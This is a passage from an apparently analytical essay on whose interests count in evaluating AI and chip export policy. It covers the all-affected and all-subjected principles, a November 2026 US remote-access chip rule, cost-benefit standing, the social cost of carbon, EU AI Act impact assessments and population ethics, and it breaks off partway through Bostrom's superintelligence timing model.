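Other theorists try to narrow the principle. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, point out that any complete version must specify whether every interest counts or only especially significant ones, and whether a person must be actually, probably or merely possibly affected. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, counts only two interests, which excludes effects such as missing a new film because the cinema was full. One is self-development, the ability to build one's capacities, which depends on things like food, schooling and health care. The other is self-determination, the ability to govern one's own life, alone and with others.

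In Warren's version, a person's claim to influence also grows with the effect on those interests. That helps with a counterexample by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which several people want to marry a woman who loves somebody else. Her choice may affect them deeply, but they obviously shouldn't get to vote on it. Warren answers that such a vote would destroy her self-determination, one of the interests the principle exists to protect. He answers the worry about a world electorate by saying that a vote is only one kind of influence. People can also have a right to sue, to protest, or to have an advocacy group speak for them.

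Angell and Huseby take the idea of proportion further and would weight each person's vote on a decision by how much that decision affects her. A town could hardly calculate such weights for a new bypass, and a government would find it even harder for a chip ban.

All the narrower versions face a deeper difficulty, because somebody must decide which interests are essential before the group can meet, and people disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about policy. An official in Washington may regard access to a frontier AI model as a commercial convenience, while a start-up founder in Nairobi may think her whole career depends on it. If the US government alone decides which interests are essential, it also decides who belongs to the group, which is the boundary problem again.

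Fung and Gray list six points on which versions of the principle differ, and each makes a difference to AI policy:

1. *Who is deciding.* Dahl and Goodin had governments in mind. Others include companies, charities and even individuals, which would cover a developer's own rules about who may use its strongest model.
2. *What type of decision.* Some theorists consider only explicit choices. Others look at the power and resources behind them, such as one country's control of chip designs.
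3. *How people have influence.* They may vote, speak at a hearing, march or join a union. A weaker, passive form obliges officials to review how a decision affects people's interests.
4. *How much influence each person has.* Everyone above some threshold might have equal influence, or influence might rise with the stake.
5. *What counts as affected.* The answers run from any possible effect on any interest to effects on fundamental interests only.
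6. *How much the principle has to justify.* It may be an alarm that prompts a closer look, a yardstick for designing institutions or the foundation of democracy itself.

People who endorse the all-affected principle can disagree widely about what it requires. One might want officials to review how a chip ban would affect Malaysians, while another might want Malaysians to vote on the ban.

Anna Stilz, another contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, doubts that having a say protects people well. A minority can vote and still lose, as Navajo people often might in American elections. Voters in a global electorate would know little about most of the questions put to them. And if outsiders can influence a community's decisions, that community governs itself less. These are strong objections to giving a vote to everyone affected, but they do not bear on whether a government should take outsiders'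 losses into account.

### Everyone who must obey

The all-subjected principle seems narrower. It starts from the idea, familiar since Locke and Rousseau, that governments, unlike competitors or bad harvests, issue commands and claim a right to obedience. People who must obey should therefore help make the commands. A foreigner who pays more for cloud computing because of an American law has lost money, but she has no duty under that law, so under this principle she has no claim to a say in it.

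This principle avoids most of Goodin's circle, because a state's jurisdiction is usually settled before any particular vote. Warren thinks its drawbacks outweigh this advantage. He argues that it was made for an age when the main task was to democratise states, and that it leaves out harms that cross borders without any legal command. He also finds it purely defensive, because it protects people against illegitimate rule but offers little on what they might want to achieve together.

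Goodin disputed that the all-subjected principle is as narrow as supposed. He had noticed in 2007 that laws already bind some foreigners abroad, and he developed the point in "Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide" (2016). Many states make it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to commit piracy or torture. Such a law binds a Norwegian fisherman who would never commit piracy, just as the law against burglary binds people who never burgle. If being bound by a law is enough to entitle someone to a say in it, the all-subjected principle also gives nearly everyone in the world a say in the laws of many countries.

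A defender can answer in two ways, but each has a problem. She might give the fisherman a say on the piracy law alone, but then each law needs its own electorate, which was one of Dahl's worries. Or she might require people to live under most of a state's laws before they get a say. That restores national electorates, but it gives no say to a foreign company that must obey one American regulation, even if that regulation could ruin it.

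### Everyone whom the state coerces

Arash Abizadeh applied the coercion test to borders in "Democratic Theory and Border Coercion" (2008). He argued that coercion sets back people's autonomy, so a state must justify it to everyone it coerces, and a democracy does so by letting them take part. Armed border guards coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so he concluded that foreigners are also entitled to a say in the border regime. In *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012), he argued that democratic theory cannot justify power by appealing to "the people" while taking the limits of that people as given, because the people has no limits in principle.

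The coercion test differs from the other two. A price rise can affect someone without coercing her, and a refugee may count as coerced when a navy turns back her boat, even though she has no duty to obey that navy's government. The main dispute is over what counts as coercion. David Miller, for example, denies that closing off a single option is enough.

Chip controls are more complicated than Abizadeh's border case because a border guard threatens the person the state wants to keep out, while an export control usually threatens the seller.

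### The chip rule of November 2026

A new US rule on advanced chips and remote access to them took effect on 19 November 2026. American law already required a licence to send such chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere because the Commerce Department did not treat cloud computing as an export. The new rule considerably narrows the department's position without overturning it, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) discusses the rule alongside Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia and that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

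The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sets out two main licence requirements for chips in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). One depends on a data centre's customers. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places also count. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

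Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. Data centres that operate as one network count together towards it.

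The requirement applies even to chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, its operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get a licence. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese online shop can keep renting chips to suggest products to its customers.

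Under the other requirement, advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement does not apply if the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the sender files reports. A data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor can therefore receive chips without this licence if it is American-owned, but not if it is Malaysian-owned.

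Applied to five parties, the tests give these results. The hospital is hypothetical.

| Party | Does the rule affect it? | Does the rule bind it? | Does the rule coerce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-headquartered AI firm renting chips in Malaysia | Yes; it may lose them if its supplier gets no licence | Not as a tenant; yes if it exports or transfers chips itself | Disputed; the threat is to its supplier |
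| Malaysian-owned data centre | Yes; it may lose tenants, new chips and funding | Yes; it needs a licence to supply such firms above the threshold | Yes |
| The data centre's local customers | Probably, for better or worse | No | No |
| US chipmaker | Yes; it may lose sales | Yes; it needs licences and must check its customers | Yes |
| Hospital in Kenya that pays more for AI services | Yes, if prices rise | No | No |

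The rule is meant to keep computing power from companies like the Chinese firm, but the firm has no duty under the rule as long as it only rents, so the all-subjected principle gives it no claim. The coercion test might give it one. If someone threatens a landlord until he evicts his tenant, it is natural to say that they forced the tenant out, even though they never spoke to the tenant. Anyone who accepts that description should probably also say that the rule coerces the Chinese firm, though someone who thinks the firm has merely lost one of several suppliers will not.

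The Malaysian operator has the best claim under all three tests. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told Mustaffa that projects dependent on Chinese customers could have trouble finding funds. A Shanghai-based source who had managed a data centre project in Malaysia thought that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never appear. Both forecasts were made within a week of the rule, and others in the industry expected data centres with a broader range of customers to suffer less.

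The US chipmaker is also bound and coerced, but its American staff can vote and it has lobbyists in Washington. The Malaysian operator has to rely on its own government, which could not easily object because the bureau had announced it would consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

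Thomas Christiano, writing about markets in Fung and Gray's volume, describes a pattern that fits this case. The side with more at stake in a bargain typically has less power over it, because it often has poor alternatives. If influence were proportional to how much each party is affected, that side would have more power.

The rule is already in force, but the operator and the rest of the public have 60 days, until 19 January 2027, to send the bureau comments. Foreign users had no such opportunity in June 2026, when the government restricted Anthropic's models by private letter.

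The last two outsiders in the table, the local customers and the hospital, don't count under either stricter test, and it isn't certain whether the rule helps or harms them. A data centre that loses its Chinese tenants may cut prices to fill the space, and a Malaysian bank that rents chips there would then gain. If investors respond by building fewer data centres, prices could rise later in Malaysia and elsewhere. The hospital is in the table on the assumption that prices do rise.

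### Counting people without giving them a vote

Macdonald separates two principles that "all affected" can express, one about how institutions should share power and one about what powerful people should consider when they use their discretion. Macdonald defends the all-affected principle only in the first sense, and most objections to it are objections to sharing power that widely.

Evaluating a policy gives nobody any power, so those objections mostly don't apply. Goodin's circle arose because the choice of voters could change the outcome and even the options. An evaluator already has her options, such as the November rule and no rule. The rule affects the hospital whenever *u*(rule), how well the hospital fares with the rule, differs from *u*(no rule), how well it fares without it. The difference is the change *d* that an evaluator adds up under the affected-party standard. It doesn't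 depend on who the evaluator is, so the definition isn't circular, though *d* may be very hard to estimate.

The impracticality of a world electorate also stops mattering. Counting a Kenyan patient doesn't dilute an American's vote, and it doesn't reduce a community's control over its own laws, which was Stilz's concern. Dahl's worry about proportion is no longer a problem either. If the data centre's owner loses 50 points and a bank customer loses one, the owner's loss adds more to the total, without anyone needing extra votes.

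The all-subjected principle and the coercion test are poor ways to decide whom to count. Both would leave out the hospital because the Commerce Department's rule neither commands nor threatens it. But if the rule makes the software too expensive for the hospital and a patient misses a scan, her health is at the same risk as if the rule had applied to the hospital directly. A defender of these stricter tests could reply that governments change prices all the time and cannot answer for every indirect effect. That may justify denying the patient compensation or a vote, but an assessment of what the rule did should still include her.

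It is still useful to ask whether a party must obey or is coerced, because a tally of losses can miss some complaints. Suppose the Malaysian operator and the Kenyan hospital lose the same amount. The operator can also object that a government it has no part in electing threatened it with penalties. Many people would think the United States owes the operator a fuller justification for that reason. Being bound or coerced can therefore strengthen a party's claim, but parties that are neither can still have claims.

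Laura Valentini's chapter in Fung and Gray's volume supports the same distinction. As a foreigner living in Britain, she could not vote in the Brexit referendum, although it affected her greatly. She thinks she should have had some influence because she had contributed to the country's shared institutions, not merely because the result affected her. But she also holds that political decision-makers should take affected interests into account "pretty much across the board".

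Goodin's point that the list of affected people depends on the options under comparison does carry over to evaluation, because an evaluator has to choose those options. The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. The November rule makes it easier for a data centre in India to buy American chips than it would have been with the Diffusion Rule in full operation. But it changes little for an Indian data centre with no Chinese customers compared with the day before the November rule took effect. The Indian operator is therefore a large beneficiary or hardly a party at all, depending on which comparison the evaluator picks.

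## Whose gains and losses do governments count?

Governments usually add up gains and losses with cost-benefit analysis. An analyst lists a policy's effects, puts a money value on each and subtracts the costs from the benefits. The analyst normally values a benefit at the most its recipients would pay for it, and a cost at the least the people who bear it would accept as compensation. If the benefits are larger, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, though nobody requires them to.

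An analyst can't list the affected parties without knowing whose gains and losses count. Suppose a town would pay $3 million for a dam that costs $2 million, and farmers downstream in the next country would lose water worth $4 million. The dam is worth $1 million if only the town counts and minus $3 million if the farmers do too. Measuring the water more accurately won't settle which figure to use. Gayer and Viscusi (2016), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits*, trace this question back to Jeremy Bentham, who made "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" the measure of right and wrong but didn't specify who was included in that number.

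### Where, who and what

Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, explains that economists borrowed the word "standing" from the courts, where a person needs it to bring a suit. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they were counting. Their hard cases were foreigners, unauthorised immigrants, fetuses and criminals. They also distinguished several ways of giving someone standing. An adult can take part in the decision or have her preferences counted. A baby has no meaningful preferences about a vaccination programme, so either the analyst has to count its welfare directly or a representative it did not choose has to speak for it. Whittington and MacRae did not think every case could be resolved, but they wanted analysts to be more open about their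 choices.

William Trumbull replied in "Who Has Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis?" (1990) that the principles of cost-benefit analysis already settle most of these cases. Analysts take physical limits and budgets as given, and he argued that they should treat legal limits the same way. A burglar may value a stolen television at $500, but the law denies him the television, so analysts should not count his $500 as a benefit of leaving doors unlocked. Whittington and MacRae answered the same year that somebody still has to judge who has standing.

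Trumbull's solution works well for the burglar because he and the householder are subject to the same law. It works less well across borders. A foreign intelligence service that uses an American AI model to break into American networks violates American law but probably obeys its own country's. An analyst who leaves out the service's losses because it acted illegally has chosen to apply American law over the foreign law.

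In *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) divide the problem of whose gains and losses to count into three questions and note that most government agencies give only vague or permissive guidance on them.

- *Where?* The analyst has to set the boundary of the analysis, which could be a city, a country or a group of countries. For a chip control, the choice might be between the United States, the United States and its allies, and the world.
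- *Who?* Some people inside the boundary may still lack standing. Boardman and colleagues give the example of undocumented residents. In AI policy, a similar doubt could arise about the French engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco.
- *What?* An analyst may doubt whether some preferences should count even when the person does. Boardman and colleagues mention harmfully addictive goods. A rule on companion chatbots would raise the same difficulty, because a user who can't stop talking to one might pay a lot to keep it.

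### The social cost of carbon

The best-documented dispute about standing concerns climate change. The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The gas spreads throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne from a power station in Ohio does as much damage in Bangladesh as a tonne from Dhaka. US agencies used the figure to value rules that cut emissions, and most of the people who would gain from those rules live abroad.

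At first, some of the agencies reported only the damage to the United States, while others also reported global damage. In 2010 an interagency working group set common values based on global damage. It also estimated the US share at about 7 to 10 per cent using one climate model, and at 23 per cent by assuming that damage is proportional to national income. Counting global rather than only US damage therefore made the benefits of cutting emissions between about 4 and 14 times as large.

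Gayer and Viscusi objected to giving foreigners full standing in an analysis of rules that Americans pay for, though they did not dispute the working group's damage estimates. They reasoned from how American states deal with pollution. A state that cleans up a river also helps the states downstream, and it will probably do too little if it considers only its own residents. The federal government can correct this by paying part of the cost. No foreign government was paying the United States to cut emissions, so Gayer and Viscusi saw no reason for American regulators to act as though one were.

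Gayer and Viscusi also appealed to American law. The Clean Air Act aims to protect "the Nation's air resources", and courts had accepted that agencies may ignore effects on foreigners. For example, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restricted asbestos in 1989, it left out the costs to Canada. A Canadian mining company objected, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that the agency did not have to consider effects on people outside the United States. Gayer and Viscusi knew of only one earlier regulatory analysis that had counted foreigners' benefits, a 1980 study of uranium milling that included Canadians and Mexicans. They conceded that the Clean Air Act did not forbid a global figure.

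Whether a government counts benefits to foreigners could change whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. In 2014 the EPA proposed limits on carbon dioxide from power plants and estimated the climate benefits at $30 billion in 2030. The American share was between $2.1 billion and $6.9 billion, and compliance would cost $7.3 billion. On climate benefits alone, the rule passed easily if everyone counted but failed if only Americans did. With the large health benefits the EPA also expected from cleaner air, it would have passed either way. Counting foreigners mattered even less for the fuel economy rules for cars, because climate benefits were only about a tenth of their total benefits.

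Two replies to Gayer and Viscusi accept that a government may put its own citizens first. One is based on reciprocity: if the United States counts the damage its emissions do to other countries, those countries may do the same, and Americans gain from the cuts they make. Gayer and Viscusi accepted this logic, but insisted that analysts should then measure what Americans gain from foreign cuts instead of counting everything foreigners gain. They also warned that American cuts might encourage other countries to cut less.

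The size of other countries' response matters a good deal. Let *s* be the American share of the damage from each tonne, and suppose each tonne the United States cuts leads other countries to cut *k* more. Americans then gain *s*(1 + *k*) times the global value of cutting a tonne. This equals the full global value when *k* is 1/*s* − 1, which is about 3.3 if *s* is 23 per cent and 13 if *s* is 7 per cent. The United States emits roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so if every other country cut its emissions by the same percentage, *k* would be about 7. Reciprocity could therefore justify something close to the global figure even for a country that counts only its own gains, but only if nearly every other country reciprocated.

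The other reply is that damage abroad spills over to Americans. Peter Howard and Jason Schwartz argued in "Think Global" (2017) that a figure limited to damage on American soil leaves out much of the damage to Americans. A drought abroad can raise food prices in Chicago, bankrupt an American company's supplier or draw American troops into a war. These are losses to Americans, so even someone who gives foreigners no weight should include them. But nobody has estimated them well. Spillovers show that 7 per cent is probably too low, not that the right share is 100 per cent.

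Courts and presidents then disagreed over whether to count global damage. A federal appeals court upheld its use in 2016, in a case about commercial refrigerators. The first Trump administration dissolved the working group in 2017 and counted only domestic damage. It also gave less weight to the distant future. Congress's auditors found in 2020 that the new estimates were about one-seventh of the old ones. That same year, a federal district court in California rejected the domestic figure in a case about methane leaks. The Biden administration restored global counting in 2021.

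### US guidance since 2003

The social cost of carbon was an exception to the general guidance in Circular A-4, which tells agencies how to analyse regulations. The circular is issued by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews major regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies must focus on gains and losses to American citizens and residents. If they also evaluate effects abroad, they must report them separately. Their main analysis would therefore include effects on a foreign engineer living in San Francisco but not on her sister in Lyon.

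Agencies did not always follow this guidance. Gayer and Viscusi found that the EPA and the Departments of Energy and Transportation were publishing only the global benefits of cutting carbon dioxide, without the domestic figure the circular required.

The Office of Management and Budget issued a new version on 9 November 2023. It kept Americans as the default but allowed agencies to include foreigners in the main analysis if effects on them were a useful proxy for effects on Americans or on national interests such as security, if counting them might persuade other countries to cooperate, or if legal obligations supported it. The office had in effect adopted the replies from reciprocity and spillovers, without saying that a foreigner's loss matters for its own sake.

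That version lasted about fifteen months. President Trump revoked the executive order that had started the revision (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*). On 12 February 2025 the Office of Management and Budget rescinded the 2023 circular and reinstated the 2003 one. The office also replaced the 2023 version of its guidance on federal spending programmes with the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

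The current rule is for US agencies to analyse the effects on Americans and report any foreign effects separately. This format is reasonable even for someone who thinks foreigners should count equally, because readers can apply their own weights to the two sets of effects. They can't do this if an agency leaves out the foreign effects.

### A restriction counted at home and abroad

Suppose a government bars its developers from selling anyone abroad a model that is good at hacking. Networks at home suffer fewer attacks, a gain of 15 points, and developers lose sales worth 10. Some foreign networks also become safer, a gain of 8, but foreign users lose 20 because they can no longer use the model.

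| | At home | Abroad | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Costs | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Net effect | +5 | −12 | −7 |

An agency following the 2003 circular would report a net benefit of 5 and could mention the −12 separately, while an analyst who counts everyone equally would report −7, even if both accept every number in the table.

In the carbon dispute, counting effects on foreigners made emissions rules look better, because foreigners received most of the benefits and Americans paid most of the costs. It usually makes an export control look worse, because foreigners bear much of the loss. People who want global counting for carbon should therefore be prepared to accept it for chips. People who reject it for carbon can't complain when another country's analysis of its own export controls leaves out American losses.

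Gayer and Viscusi also insisted on treating benefits and costs alike. Otherwise, an official who wanted the restriction to look good might include the attacks it prevents abroad, on the grounds that cyberattacks are a global problem, but count only the costs to domestic firms. The net benefit would then be 23 − 10, or +13, which is higher than the total from counting both benefits and costs domestically or both globally.

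The choice of what to count can also change the global result. Suppose 8 of the 20 points lost abroad are losses to hostile intelligence services that wanted the model for break-ins. If the analyst doesn't count that preference, the foreign loss falls to 12 and the global total rises to +1. The restriction now passes, even though every foreign user still has equal standing. Much of the disagreement about a real export control may be about how much of the foreign loss is of this kind.

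If two similar countries both adopt this restriction, reciprocity leaves both worse off, as it did Arden and Belmar with their embargoes. Each gains 5 from its own restriction and loses 12 from the other's, for a net of −7, the same figure as in the global analysis at the start. Spillovers could also make the restriction fail for a government that cared only about its own people, if more than five-twelfths of the net foreign loss came back as lost investment or weaker alliances.

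### What the chip rules estimated

In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China, and began considering each application separately. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) classifies the rule as "significant" under the executive order that governs White House review of regulations. The only burden the notice estimates is paperwork. The department expected 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of form-filling. The hours figure is puzzling because the notice also gives 29.7 minutes as the time each application takes, which would make almost 50 hours.

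The notice contains no estimate of how much the rule would benefit Nvidia or Chinese buyers, or how much it might cost American companies that compete for the same chips. But the licence conditions show that officials considered the interests of American buyers. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, and total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. The conditions do not protect buyers in countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, who might also have to wait longer for chips.

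An earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), followed a similar pattern. It required more checks in the chip supply chain. The bureau estimated 375 more licence applications a year and 385 more hours of work for the companies that file, according to PRIA's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, a summary of a later correction to the rule.

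Agencies produced these figures under a law that requires them to estimate how long their forms take to complete. The law was not meant to measure the effects of an export control. An hour spent on an application costs a company perhaps a hundred dollars, but the company can lose a data centre if the application is refused.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips affects chip factories and designers as well as the data centres and tenants it is best known for. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule leaves them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is located, or has its parent company, in certain countries. A designer of a harmless chip in one of those countries could therefore have trouble getting it made. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes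 the rule's purpose only in terms of US national security and foreign policy, so the designer's loss is easy to miss.

Officials can fairly reply that nobody can put a reliable value on preventing a foreign army from training a better model, and that giving a precise figure for the costs and none for the benefits could make a good rule look bad. Circular A-4 offers a way round this called threshold analysis, in which the analyst estimates the costs and then works out how large the unmeasured benefit would have to be to justify them. In the invented restriction, security at home would have to be worth at least 10 points if only residents count, and at least 22 if everyone does. An official who is confident that it is worth 15 points, but not that it is worth 22, would know that her support for the restriction depends on giving foreigners less weight.

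The statute behind the controls doesn't require her to go that far. It calls for full consideration of the impact on the American economy and doesn't mention other countries' economies.

### How AI law looks for affected people

An analyst who counts everyone's gains and losses still has to identify who is affected. AI law has its own methods for this, and the best known is in the European Union's AI Act. Article 27 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk AI system. These organisations are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess people's credit or to price their life and health insurance.

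Suppose a city wants to use software to rank applications for housing benefit. Article 27 requires the city to describe how it will use the software, for how long and how often. It must also identify "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" and the specific risks to each. It must explain who will supervise the software and what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to a regulator.

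The Act has its own rules on the questions in Boardman and colleagues. It covers affected people located in the Union, whatever their citizenship. They must be "natural persons", so a landlord counts only if he is an individual, not a property company. The Act considers effects on their fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, which leaves out many gains and losses an economist would include. For example, the city does not have to record a tenant's gain from getting his money two weeks sooner.

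The city can draw up the list of affected groups without speaking to anyone on it. The European Parliament wanted organisations to involve representatives of those groups as far as possible. The final Act mentions this only in its preamble, which suggests that organisations could involve them where appropriate.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, pays more attention to the search itself. Its committee on AI adopted a method known as HUDERIA in November 2024 to help governments apply the Council's treaty on AI. The method is not binding. It has four parts:

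1. An analysis of the system's context identifies risk factors and helps to decide whether a full assessment is worthwhile.
2. The assessors consult people who may be affected, to find out who they are and to check whether the suspected harms are real.
3. The assessors judge how serious each harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is.
4. They draw up a plan to prevent or reduce the harms and to give people a remedy.

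David Leslie and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute published an earlier proposal for this method in 2022. It included a step called positionality reflection, in which members of the project team write down their own backgrounds and consider whom they might overlook as a result. A team of healthy graduates in their thirties might notice that none of them has ever claimed a disability benefit. This precaution takes little effort, but it works only if people can imagine what they don't know.

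A more direct approach is to let people identify themselves. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions, gives rights to "the public concerned", which includes anyone likely to be affected and anyone with an interest in the decision. An environmental group counts without proving that it has lost anything. Public comment on the November chip rule is similar. Anyone can write to the bureau, and a company can keep commercial secrets out of the published version of its comment, so a data centre operator can report exactly which contracts it expects to lose.

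Open invitations to comment reach people whom officials would never have thought of, but they favour those who are organised and already know about the decision. In "A Bias Towards Business?" (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined about 30 US rules and nearly 1,700 comments, and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. The hospital in Kenya that pays more for AI services because of a chip rule is unlikely to comment, since it can't tell from its bill why the price went up.

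### Whether organisations follow the guidance

Article 27 does not apply yet, so the evidence on practice comes from elsewhere. Emma Kallina, Thomas Bohné and Jat Singh read 56 guidance documents, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed 10 for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025). The guidance recommended involving affected people in order to share power with them, anticipate risks and improve public oversight, but the companies consulted people mostly to please customers or comply with the law. A company that consults for those reasons will probably hear from its customers, such as a bank that buys software for judging loan applications, and miss the people on whom they use the product, such as the loan applicants.

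Legal duties do not guarantee better results. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and the law gives employers a lot of freedom to decide that it doesn't cover their tools. An applicant who sees no notice can't tell whether the employer used no software to judge her or used it without telling her. If software did judge her, she won't know that an invitation to affected people includes her.

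### People affected by the rule itself

All these methods begin with an AI system and look for the people it may affect. An AI governance policy can also hurt people by keeping a system away from them. Suppose a public hospital in Lyon assesses a model that helps doctors read scans, and lists the patients whose tumours the model might miss. If a foreign government then cuts off the hospital's access, the patients at risk become those whose tumours the model would have caught, and nothing in Article 27 requires anybody to look for them. If the ban comes before the hospital buys the model, the hospital never deploys it, so no assessment takes place.

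A government that relied only on such assessments when drafting AI rules would therefore identify the people a restriction might protect much better than those it might deprive. Trade lobbies partly make up for this by publicising their own members' losses, but they are less likely to speak for a patient in another country who never learns that the restricted model existed.

An evaluator looking for the people a restriction deprives has to start with the transactions it stops. For the November chip rule, she would list the sales and rentals that now need a licence, then the buyers and sellers, then the people who rely on the buyers. At each step she would check whether those affected have a substitute, because a bank that can rent the same chips elsewhere at the same price has lost little.

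The European Commission did something like this when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. Its impact assessment estimated that the supplier of a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would pay about €6,000 to €7,000 to comply, plus up to €7,500 for checks. It also estimated what organisations using such systems would spend on staff to supervise them. These estimates went much further than counting hours of paperwork, but they mostly covered companies that would go on selling and using AI under the Act. It is much harder to estimate the loss to someone in Portugal or Poland who would have benefited from a product that its maker decided not to launch in Europe.

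## Do future people and AI systems count?

An evaluator who looked hard enough could find a customer in Poland who never gets a product because of the AI Act. The evaluator couldn't find the people who will be born in 2150, because they don't exist yet, and nobody knows whether an AI system has any interests.

The decision to count future people can matter more than everything else in an evaluation. The invented ten-year ban on frontier training had to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.55 percentage points to break even when only people already alive were counted. If a catastrophe would also do nine times as much harm to future people as to the living, the ban breaks even at 0.055 percentage points.

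### Two views of extinction

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Suppose everybody now alive decided to have no children and lived a long, happy life. On this view, nothing bad would have happened unless some of them minded being the last. On an *impersonal view*, the value of an outcome doesn't depend on whose lives it contains, so the end of humanity would be a huge loss because billions of good lives would never take place.

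Both views have awkward implications. The person-affecting view fits the common belief that a couple who decide against having a child have not let that child down. But the view makes it hard to explain why they should avoid conceiving a child who is certain to suffer terribly. The simplest impersonal view adds up everyone's well-being, so it ranks an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller, very happy one. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

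### When a policy changes who is born

Parfit also described the best-known difficulty for person-affecting views, the *non-identity problem*, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a few months later, they would have had a different child. Parfit imagined a community that decides to use up its natural resources, which makes people's lives slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The decision also changes whom people marry and when they have children, so after three centuries nobody alive would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. Provided their lives are still worth living, the decision was not worse for any of them.

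AI policies can change who is born. Suppose a chip embargo moves a data centre from Malaysia to Texas. Engineers move too, meet different partners and have different children, and the differences spread with each generation. Suppose the embargo also starts a long rivalry that leaves the world of 2250 poor and dangerous. A woman born that year would not have been born without the embargo, so she can't truthfully say that it left her worse off. The counterfactual comparative account holds that an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On that account, the embargo did not harm her.

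Parfit thought the community had still chosen badly, and that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. Governments mostly act as if he were right. Analysts who estimate the social cost of carbon include flood damage in 2150 without asking whether the flooded families would have existed under a different policy. But agreeing with Parfit doesn't commit anyone to the impersonal view of extinction. In his example, people live in the distant future whichever policy the community picks, and one can care how well future people live without thinking it would be bad if there were none.

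*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues from the non-identity problem that a person-affecting view in practice gives weight mainly to people who already exist, because almost any action that matters much to the distant future also changes who will live then. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of over 10 million years in humanity's spread through space if it cuts the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point, because galaxies last for billions of years. But someone with a person-affecting view has to balance safety against speed, because existing people would die of old age during such a delay.

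### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom returned to the person-affecting side of this comparison 23 years later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers when people now alive should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

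His simplest model has three assumptions:

- Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide, and the median age is a little over 30.
- With it, new medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people live for another 1,400 years on average.
- The launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody immediately.

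Launching now therefore gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. The launch raises life expectancy if

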